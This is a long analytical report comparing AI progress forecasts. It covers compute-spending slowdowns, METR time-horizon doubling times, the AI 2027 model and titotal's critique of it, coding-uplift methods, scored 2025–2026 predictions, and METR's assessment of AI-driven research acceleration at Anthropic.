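The models disagree less about when the slowdown will start than about how severe it will be.

| Forecast | When growth slows | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and Ho | Gradually from 2025 | 2.2x | About 1.3x by a trillion dollars |
| Whitfill and colleagues | About 2028 | Past trend | OpenAI's planned rate for 2029–2030 |
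| Nesov, 2025 | 2028 to 2029 | 3.55x | 1.4x, later about 1.55x |
| 80,000 Hours | From about 2029 | 3x | 1.5x |
| AI Futures Project, experiments only | Gradually to 2030 | 3x | 2x |

The 1.3x figure for Edelman and Ho is based on the interpretation of their rule that reproduces the five-year delay. The rates measure different things, ranging from one company's spending to the total compute available for AI, so only the size of each fall can be compared.

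Earlier predictions of a slowdown were premature. In January 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that the slowdown "may have already begun" because training was expensive and chips were scarce. But training compute for leading language models has kept growing rapidly.

So far, money has also been less of a constraint than the 2025 forecasts assumed. Epoch AI now estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has grown 3x a year in recent years, compared with the 2.2x in Edelman and Ho's calculation. At 3x, $15 billion becomes $1 trillion in 3.8 years, by early 2029. Anthropic's annual compute spending, now almost $40 billion, will pass $140 billion in about 11 months if it keeps growing 4x a year. That spending covers customers' use as well as training, so Anthropic will not necessarily build a $140 billion training system, but a company spending at that rate could afford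 one.

Revenue data support the same conclusion. 80,000 Hours estimates that the revenue of leading AI developers is about $100 billion a year, and that it grew 4.7x in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5x a year in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue would pass $1 trillion in 1.4 years if it kept growing at 5.5x a year, or in 2.1 years at 3x a year. Spending would now reach a budget limit in 2028 only if revenue growth collapsed first, which could happen if AI remains poor at long, loosely defined work.

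The evidence for a limit on chips is stronger. Worldwide AI chip sales are already growing more slowly, and leading developers cannot outpace the market forever by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined compute grew 4x a year while the world's total grew 2.6x, a 25% share would grow to 100% in 3.2 years, in the second half of 2028. Google, Meta and other buyers will not give up all their chips, so the three companies would have to slow down sooner unless chip production speeds up.

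## Extrapolating AI time horizons when doubling times change

The doubling time of AI time horizons has fallen from about seven months to about four, and forecasters who extend the trend disagree about whether it will keep falling. This disagreement shifts the forecast date by only a few weeks for tasks that take people a month, but by a year or more for tasks that would take them ten years.

### How METR measures a time horizon

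For the first version, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning, that software can score automatically. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task requires a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies. Professionals with about five years of experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and METR used the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length.

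AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. They succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and METR fits h and β to one agent's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones, which implies a β between 0.8 and 1. In the middle of that range, an agent has a 12% chance of completing a task ten times as long as its time horizon.

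A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks that are about as long as its 50% time horizon. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR finds the trend by plotting the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. As Fithian points out, METR estimates the time horizons without using release dates, so the method does not presuppose exponential growth. The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025, an increase of 11.7 doublings. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days (6.8 months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

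Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's time horizon. If the tasks of a given length happen to be easy, every model's time horizon comes out too long, which shifts the line but changes its slope little. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this view. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it may be based on a few attempts or a guess. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons changed more, rising by 28% to 47% when failed human attempts were counted.

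The slope may be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. METR's figures for the long tasks would then be too low for an average professional. This would understate the newest models' time horizons relative to those of older models, so the true doubling time would be shorter than estimated.

### How the fitted doubling time fell

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the collection to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different testing software, which had little effect on the results.

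The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131 (4.3 months), with an interval of 107 to 161 days. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

Part of this change came from measuring the same models again on the new tasks. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. This widened the gap between the two models from 5.7 doublings to 6.5. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The intervals for the 165-day and 131-day doubling times overlap, so the revision alone is weak evidence that progress was faster than METR had thought.

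The evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Even with the larger collection, the interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of 2.1 doublings. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and Kinniment and colleagues put the new doubling time at 3.6 months.

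Uneven task difficulty could also make growth appear to accelerate. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a small gain in ability can carry a model across that whole range. Models crossed it between GPT-4, with a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes. The time between those two releases covers most of the period when growth seemed to speed up. But this range can't explain the pace in 2025, because growth stayed fast after models had passed it. Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a time horizon 2.4 doublings longer, which is a doubling every 3.7 months.

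Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress also sped up on three other metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have used reinforcement learning most heavily in these fields because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth metric, a set of machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools, though it had too little early data to rule one out. The faster doubling time is therefore good evidence of how quickly AI is improving at work with checkable answers, but weaker evidence for other work.

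### Dates for month-long and year-long tasks

The table converts each doubling time into dates from the same starting point, a 50% time horizon of 27 hours in late November 2026. This is the longest horizon Kinniment and colleagues report for public models on the new tasks with checkable answers. A month-long task (167 working hours) is 2.6 doublings away, and a year-long task (2,004 hours) is 6.2. The dates in brackets use the ends of the 95% intervals.

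| Trend | Doubling time (months) | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, models from 2019 to 2025 | 6.8 (5.5 to 7.9) | May 2028 (January to August 2028) | May 2030 (September 2029 to December 2030) |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.3) | October 2027 (August 2027 to January 2028) | February 2029 (September 2028 to August 2029) |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 2.9 | July 2027 | May 2028 |
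| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 | September 2027 | October 2028 |

The four trends give forecasts within ten months of one another for when AI will be able to do month-long tasks, but their forecasts for year-long tasks span two years. That range is wider than any single trend's interval, so the choice of period affects the year-long forecast more than the statistical error within a period does.

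The starting time horizon is also uncertain. According to ErnestScribbler, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change all the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. That is about four months at the latest pace and eight at the original one. The choice of people to time matters even more. When METR compared groups on its own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Time horizons based on the maintainers' times would be 2.3 to 4.2 doublings shorter, which adds 8 to 15 months to every date in the last row.

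Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add another seven to nine months at the latest pace, if 80% time horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% time horizons.

### Shrinking doublings in the *AI 2027* model

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 gave about 45% of its weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. It gave a similar weight to exponential growth and about 10% to growth that slows down.

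The model forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do everything a leading AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. In its superexponential case, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 10% shorter than the last, the time horizon after t months is:

H(t) = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58

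The exponent is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9. The time horizon is 38 hours after two years, about five working years after three years, and 6,800 working years after three and a half years. At 45 months, the formula divides by zero. After that, it gives complex numbers, as titotal found by entering the year 2030.

The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, disagreed widely about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland chose ten years and Jurkovic six weeks, which are 6.3 doublings apart. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, Lifland's threshold takes 28 months longer to reach than Jurkovic's. With superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it takes less than eight months longer, so the two forecasts look much closer than the forecasters' views about the threshold were.

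The next table shows how long successive doublings take in total if the first lasts seven months, METR's original figure.

| Doublings | No shrinkage (months) | 5% shrinkage (months) | 10% shrinkage (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 56 | 46 |
| 20 | 140 | 90 | 61 |
| 40 | 280 | 122 | 69 |
| Any number | No limit | 140 | 70 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings takes less than 70 months, the time that ten take at a constant pace. Reducing the shrinkage to 5% raises this limit to 140 months but adds only about ten months to the first ten doublings. Data covering ten doublings would therefore have to be precise to distinguish the two rates.

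Shrinkage matters less for the thresholds people discuss most often. With a starting time horizon of 27 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months, 10% shrinkage moves the forecast date for month-long tasks about three weeks earlier and the date for year-long tasks five months earlier, to April 2028. The date for ten-year tasks moves from September 2029 to October 2028.

### Why doublings might get shorter

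Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued that the trend has to become superexponential at some point. Suppose an AI system can reliably do tasks that take a professional ten years. At a constant pace, it would take four more doublings, and perhaps two more years of development, before AI could do tasks that take 160 years. Kokotajlo finds this implausible, because a 160-year project requires hardly any skills that a ten-year project doesn't. An AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches.

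Whether an infinite time horizon makes sense depends on what a time horizon measures. It makes no sense if task length stands for intrinsic difficulty, because there will always be tasks too hard for any system. The AI Futures Project instead defines time horizons relative to people, so an infinite horizon only requires a system to succeed at whatever people can do. Its forecasters give an example with sped-up programmers. If a person succeeds at some very long task only 2% of the time, an equally able system working 100 times faster could make 100 attempts in the same period. It would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, which would meet the 80% standard if it could recognise the success.

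Even on this definition, the limit need not imply an early date. A constant doubling time implies that AI will never reach an infinite time horizon, but one commenter pointed out that this may only mean the threshold is further away than forecasters thought. Only someone who already believed that AI would surpass people by a certain date would have reason to expect faster growth. The same commenter noted that METR counts only successful human attempts. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but most mathematicians would have failed however long they had. An AI system that succeeds at half of all such tasks might already be better than people, even with a finite time horizon.

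Superexponential growth in time horizons could also reflect the choice of scale. If researchers had measured chess programs by how long a grandmaster must think per move to beat them, the figure would have become infinite once programs surpassed all grandmasters, even though the programs' actual strength rose smoothly. The choice of scale would not make a forecast wrong if its threshold uses the same scale.

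The argument about skills is more useful to a forecaster, because it applies before AI reaches human level. Lifland expects that very short tasks mainly require specialised knowledge, while long ones mainly require planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. These abilities apply to projects of any length, so improving them might lengthen the time horizon several-fold. The *AI 2027* forecasters guessed that extending the horizon from one week to one year would be about half as hard as extending it from one hour to one week. Each step is between five and six doublings. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling time falls by a little less than half over that many doublings, so the guess roughly matches their model.

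Titotal doubted the guess because examples and tutorials exist for many short tasks but few long ones, and this shortage would matter more for AI systems that learn from large amounts of data. An amateur might get through a week-long programming job by following instructions, but a year-long one needs someone with experience. Neither side had a measurement to support its view.

AI may also shorten doubling times by speeding up research. The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.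 However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Public models' time horizons also show no clear acceleration in 2026, since the latest doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the two recent figures in *Time Horizon 1.1*.

A forecaster who includes this effect has to avoid counting it twice. If AI was helping researchers during the years used to fit the trend, the doubling time already reflects some of that help. The *AI 2027* model added a research speed-up to all its growth curves, so even its exponential case grew faster than exponentially, and its superexponential case had this speed-up on top of the acceleration built into the curve.

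### Titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, titotal published a critique of the model's equations and code. The central objection was that the superexponential curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the present time horizon. The AI Futures Project later replied that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the pace depends on how capable AI is, not on the date.

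A millisecond is about 20 doublings below 15 minutes. If the doubling time is five months at 15 minutes and each earlier doubling took 1/0.9 times as long as the next, the doubling time at a millisecond is 40 months. This correction raises the limit from 50 months to more than 33 years. It makes the curve consistent, but it isn't evidence that time horizons follow the curve.

Titotal extended the curve backward and found that it fit METR's earlier measurements poorly. The research speed-up also looked wrong, because it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI assistance sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

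The forecasters traced much of this to an error in their code. In the model, research started at 1.1 times its unaided speed and reached 8.5 times with a superhuman coder. Halfway between, the code used the geometric mean of these speeds, √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.1. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains above 1, which gives a speed of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.9. The original version therefore sped up research far too early. It also gave speeds below 1 for the past, which would mean that AI had once slowed researchers down.

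Correcting the error made the median date about nine months later. The superexponential curve then fit past data much better, and the exponential curve fit worse. The forecasters admitted that this was partly luck, because they had not compared the model with past data before publishing it. Together, all the corrections and improvements, including those prompted by another critic, lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

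Titotal and the forecasters agreed that the data cannot determine the shape of the curve. Titotal fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters, and both fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a time horizon of a few months. The forecasters said this demonstration could have appeared on their own blog.

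METR found that an exponential curve fit the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity in a finite time. Either steady shrinkage or a single jump to a faster exponential around 2024 could explain the later fall in the doubling time. With shrinkage of 10% per doubling, a doubling time of 6.8 months falls to 3.6 after six doublings, roughly the change that METR has measured. If that shrinkage continues, the doubling time should fall to about two months after another six doublings. If there was a single jump, it should stay near 3.6 months.

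Titotal also objected to the forecasters' arguments for superexponential growth. One was that the delay between training a model and releasing it was getting shorter. Titotal pointed out that shorter delays bring recent models' release dates closer together, so true progress would be slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove this argument. The forecasters conceded that their original thinking on superexponential growth had been underdeveloped, but said they should have given it more than 45% weight, mainly because of the arguments about infinite time horizons and planning skills.

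The forecasters had called the time-horizon method a simplified version of their preferred one, "benchmarks and gaps". That method starts with the date when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. In their write-up, they fitted a curve to past scores to estimate this date, but titotal discovered that the simulation instead used a range of dates entered by each forecaster. Lifland explained that the fit had informed those ranges, though Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the fit's 80% interval. Benchmarks and gaps then extends time horizons with the same growth curves as the time-horizon method, so it was not an independent check on those curves.

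The broadest disagreement was about whether such a model should influence anyone's decisions. Titotal thought people should not base life choices on a model without strong theory or testing behind it. The forecasters answered that decisions such as whether to start law school depend on some view of AI's future, and that combining a flawed model with judgment is better than using judgment alone. This is a reasonable defence of building models, but it is less convincing for the 10% shrinkage rate, a precise figure that was not based on any measurement and moved the forecast more than most of the data did.

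### The AI Futures Model's doubling assumptions

The project replaced the *AI 2027* model with the AI Futures Model at the end of 2025. The new model still assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less than the one before, but it measures this in effective compute instead of time. Each doubling requires d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. The forecasters' median for d is 0.92, a reduction of 8% per doubling. They considered 0.7 too aggressive, partly because it fit the past badly.

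Measuring in effective compute lets the model combine two effects: each doubling of the time horizon requires less effective compute than the last, and the growth rate of effective compute can change. If that growth rate fell by 8% from each doubling to the next, the two effects would cancel and time horizons would grow exponentially over time. If AI sped up research, each doubling would take over 8% less time than the one before.

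Setting d to 1 gives plain exponential growth in effective compute. The next table shows how much this matters, using a simplified calculation that starts from an 80% time horizon of two hours and keeps the growth rate of effective compute constant. The two thresholds, three years and one year, are Kokotajlo's successive medians for the 80% time horizon of an automated coder.

| First doubling (months) | Required time horizon | 8% shrinkage, d = 0.92 (months) | No shrinkage, d = 1 (months) |
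|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 3 years | 43 | 64 |
| 4 | 3 years | 31 | 46 |
| 4 | 1 year | 28 | 40 |

Switching to exponential growth lengthens the wait by 42% to 49%. The full model would give different figures because it also includes AI speeding up research before the automated coder arrives.

The table's rows correspond to an actual revision in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), which moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had cut the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because *Time Horizon 1.1* showed a faster trend and newly tested models had continued it. Kokotajlo also lowered the required time horizon from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

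In the simplified calculation with 8% shrinkage, the shorter doubling time brings the forecast date forward by 12 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by another three. This suggests that the change in doubling time accounts for most of the shift of about a year and a half. Lifland's median supports this, since it moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 after a smaller cut in the doubling time, to 4.5 months, and Kokotajlo and colleagues mention no change in Lifland's requirement.

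The revision also shows how sensitive such forecasts are to short-term data. The median moved by about 18 months in one quarter, although the model's structure did not change. If the faster pace since 2024 is a temporary effect of reinforcement learning, a return to seven-month doublings would make the forecast date later by more than the revision had made it earlier.

### From time horizons to coding uplift

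By August 2026, the forecasters preferred a measure other than time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Experts also disagree strongly about superexponential growth, and their views lead to very different forecast dates.

The preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of programmers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the method assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. If the present uplift is U, the uplift of an automated coder is A and the gain doubles every d months, the wait is

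T = d × log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. The 4.2 doublings this requires take 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

The choice of threshold matters much less for coding uplift than for time horizons. Raising the uplift threshold from 20 to 32, the full model's median for the automated coder, adds less than four months. The time-horizon thresholds of six weeks and ten years that Jurkovic and Lifland used in 2025 would be 25 months apart at a constant doubling time of four months. The forecasters still expect coding uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, but the threshold is only about four doublings away, so the doubling time shrinks less before uplift reaches it.

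The present level of uplift is much harder to establish. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this result was biased downward because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their uplift at 4 on average. The next table varies only the present uplift.

| Present uplift | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
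|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The doubling time is uncertain too. Anthropic's surveys showed average uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model available at the later survey was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo raised it to five months, mainly in deference to other researchers. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant overestimate would affect the level of uplift more than the doubling time, but one that grew with enthusiasm for the tools would make the doubling time look too short.

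Using coding uplift therefore replaces an uncertain threshold and growth curve with an uncertain starting point. That is probably an improvement, because better studies can measure present uplift, whereas nobody can yet observe how AI will handle ten-year tasks. The forecasters tried company revenue as a third measure, and all three gave similar dates for the automated coder. They found this somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for each method while knowing what the others implied, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts.

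The measures also did little to reduce disagreement among the forecasters. In their August 2026 forecasts, which assume that companies advance as fast as they technically can, the median arrival date for the automated coder was November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They differed far more on the date by which they gave a 90% chance of arrival, which was April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland.

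## Forecasts compared with what happened

A forecast date can be wrong because the resource grew faster or slower than expected, because the threshold was higher or lower than assumed, or because the forecaster measured something other than what the milestone requires. Growth rates are the easiest to check because data arrive every year, whereas nobody can observe a threshold until someone reaches it.

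### Davidson's model with measured growth rates

In 2025 John Crox re-ran Tom Davidson's model, in which AI speeds up its own development, using growth rates that Epoch AI had measured since 2020. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Most of the difference came from algorithmic progress, which was about 3x a year instead of the expected 1.3x. According to the essay, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with the measured rates.

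The essay estimates that the threshold is about twelve orders of magnitude away. Covering that distance takes 21.6 years at 3.6x growth a year and 11.7 years at 10.7x, a difference of almost ten years.

Crox's own figures are different. Crox put growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5x a year and the measured rate at about 12x.

| Growth of effective compute | Whose figure | OOM per year | Years for 12 OOM |
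|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | Crox, for Davidson's model | 0.40 | 30.2 |
| 3.6x | Alexander, for Cotra and Davidson | 0.56 | 21.6 |
| 10.7x | Alexander, measured | 1.03 | 11.7 |
| 12x | Crox, measured | 1.08 | 11.1 |

The measured growth rates nearly agree, but the two rates given for what forecasters had expected imply times to the threshold almost nine years apart. The lower rate fits the forecasters' models better. Davidson's settings imply annual growth of about 1.9x in physical compute and 1.25x in algorithms, or 2.4x together, and Cotra's rate before any limits applied was about 2.5x. The essay also gives 3.6x as Epoch AI's measured growth in physical compute, so its use for the earlier forecasts may be a mistake.

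The diagnosis depends on whose figures are used. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the growth the forecast missed on Alexander's figures, but only a little over half on Crox's, because Crox's also show physical compute growing about twice as fast as Davidson assumed. Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. With that correction, the wait would be 13 years on Alexander's figures and 16 on Crox's.

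Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from an old image-recognition task. According to the essay, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Researchers had already found most of the savings available on the easy task. Even with a faster rate, Cotra's model would still have limited total algorithmic gains.

Growth rates explain only part of the 2030 date, because Crox also lowered the threshold. Davidson had assumed that full automation of the economy would take 10^36 operations with 2022 algorithms. Crox lowered this to 2 × 10^32, judging that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and keeping Davidson's estimate of six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation.

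| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth | Late 2034 |
| Lower threshold | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Lowering the threshold by 3.7 orders of magnitude moved the date by eight years on its own, more than the faster growth did. The 2030 figure is the mean date from a further exercise, in which Crox let growth slow gradually and varied the assumptions about automation. The dates ranged from 2026 to 2035.

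The re-run makes one correction based on measurements and another, which affects the result at least as much, based on a guess about how much work AI could do in 2024. Its agreement with current expectations is weak evidence for the threshold, because those expectations are based on observing the same systems. The most aggressive scenario, full automation by the end of 2026, has not come true. The spending in Crox's central scenario was too low, since developers would train the leading models of 2027 in data centres costing about $10 billion, and Nesov put the cost of the largest training systems of 2026 at more than twice that.

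Alexander finds the history encouraging for forecasters because correcting one or two inputs turns a bad forecast into a good one. Critics think Biological Anchors doesn't deserve this partial vindication. They say Yudkowsky's objection was that Cotra's thresholds had no connection to how AI works, which a better growth rate doesn't address. Nematode worms supply most of the computation in the evolution anchor, and the critics take this as a sign that the procedure for choosing thresholds went wrong. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, but the middle ones could still be wrong even if they do.

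They also argue that much recent progress came from letting models reason for longer before answering, which training compute does not measure. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations used about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. A defender of Cotra answered that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it gives a limited boost and the long-run trend still depends on training.

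The critics are right about the threshold, as no observation since 2020 has confirmed any of the anchors. Only the shortest anchor looks clearly wrong, because AI systems have long been able to do tasks that take people seconds. The critics' case against measuring progress in effective compute is weaker, since the measured growth explains why AI improved faster than Cotra expected.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

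On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a value between 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this slightly in case the recent pace was faster.

Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

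By late November, the longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported for public models was 27 hours, close to the January median and far below the March guess. But this figure was measured on new, harder tasks. Growth from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean a doubling every eight months, whereas they estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. The old and new scales are probably not comparable, so the result doesn't show that the January forecast was right or that the March one was wrong.

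*METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of spending on compute. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still 10x a year, so growth had not slowed by November.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reviewed an earlier argument that rapid growth in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) read the superexponential curve in *AI 2027* as predicting a horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon at that success rate was 25 minutes. The 80% horizon did not reach three hours until April 2026, so the curve was at least three months too early. But growth from 25 minutes to three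 hours in eight months is a doubling every 2.8 months, so it would have been a mistake to conclude in August 2025 that progress was slow.

Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, made the broadest comparison. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against about 18 months of progress.

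| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
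| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but usually still underestimated it. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. According to Todd, expecting their six-month predictions to take between six and 18 months would have worked well.

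Todd attributes his errors partly to uncertainty about the growth rate. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the two trends. This explains only modest errors. Over 18 months, a time horizon grows 5.9-fold if it doubles every seven months and 22.6-fold if it doubles every four. If the faster trend holds, a forecast halfway between them on a logarithmic scale is too low by a factor of about two, or four months of growth.

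Todd was much further off on FrontierMath. He had mistakenly treated benchmark points as roughly equal steps, when a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. His two forecasts imply that the odds of success would double about every eight months from the end of 2026. The actual odds doubled every two months between the end of 2025 and September 2026.

The forecasts about open problems set the threshold too high. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas. The gap turned out to be small. A forecaster who had the correct growth rate but assumed that AI had further to go would still have predicted too late a date.

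Todd chose which forecasts to score, and many of them concern mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now. The revenue record is mixed too, since Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

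All these tests concern public models. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. Their main estimate was a pace about twice the earlier one, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It applies only to well-specified tasks.

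The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

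According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include the reasons for thinking that AI automation is the main cause of the faster progress. Mowshowitz points out that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing. Outsiders can therefore examine the evidence that progress sped up but little of the evidence for why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

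Anthropic's account had been more cautious in public than in private. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

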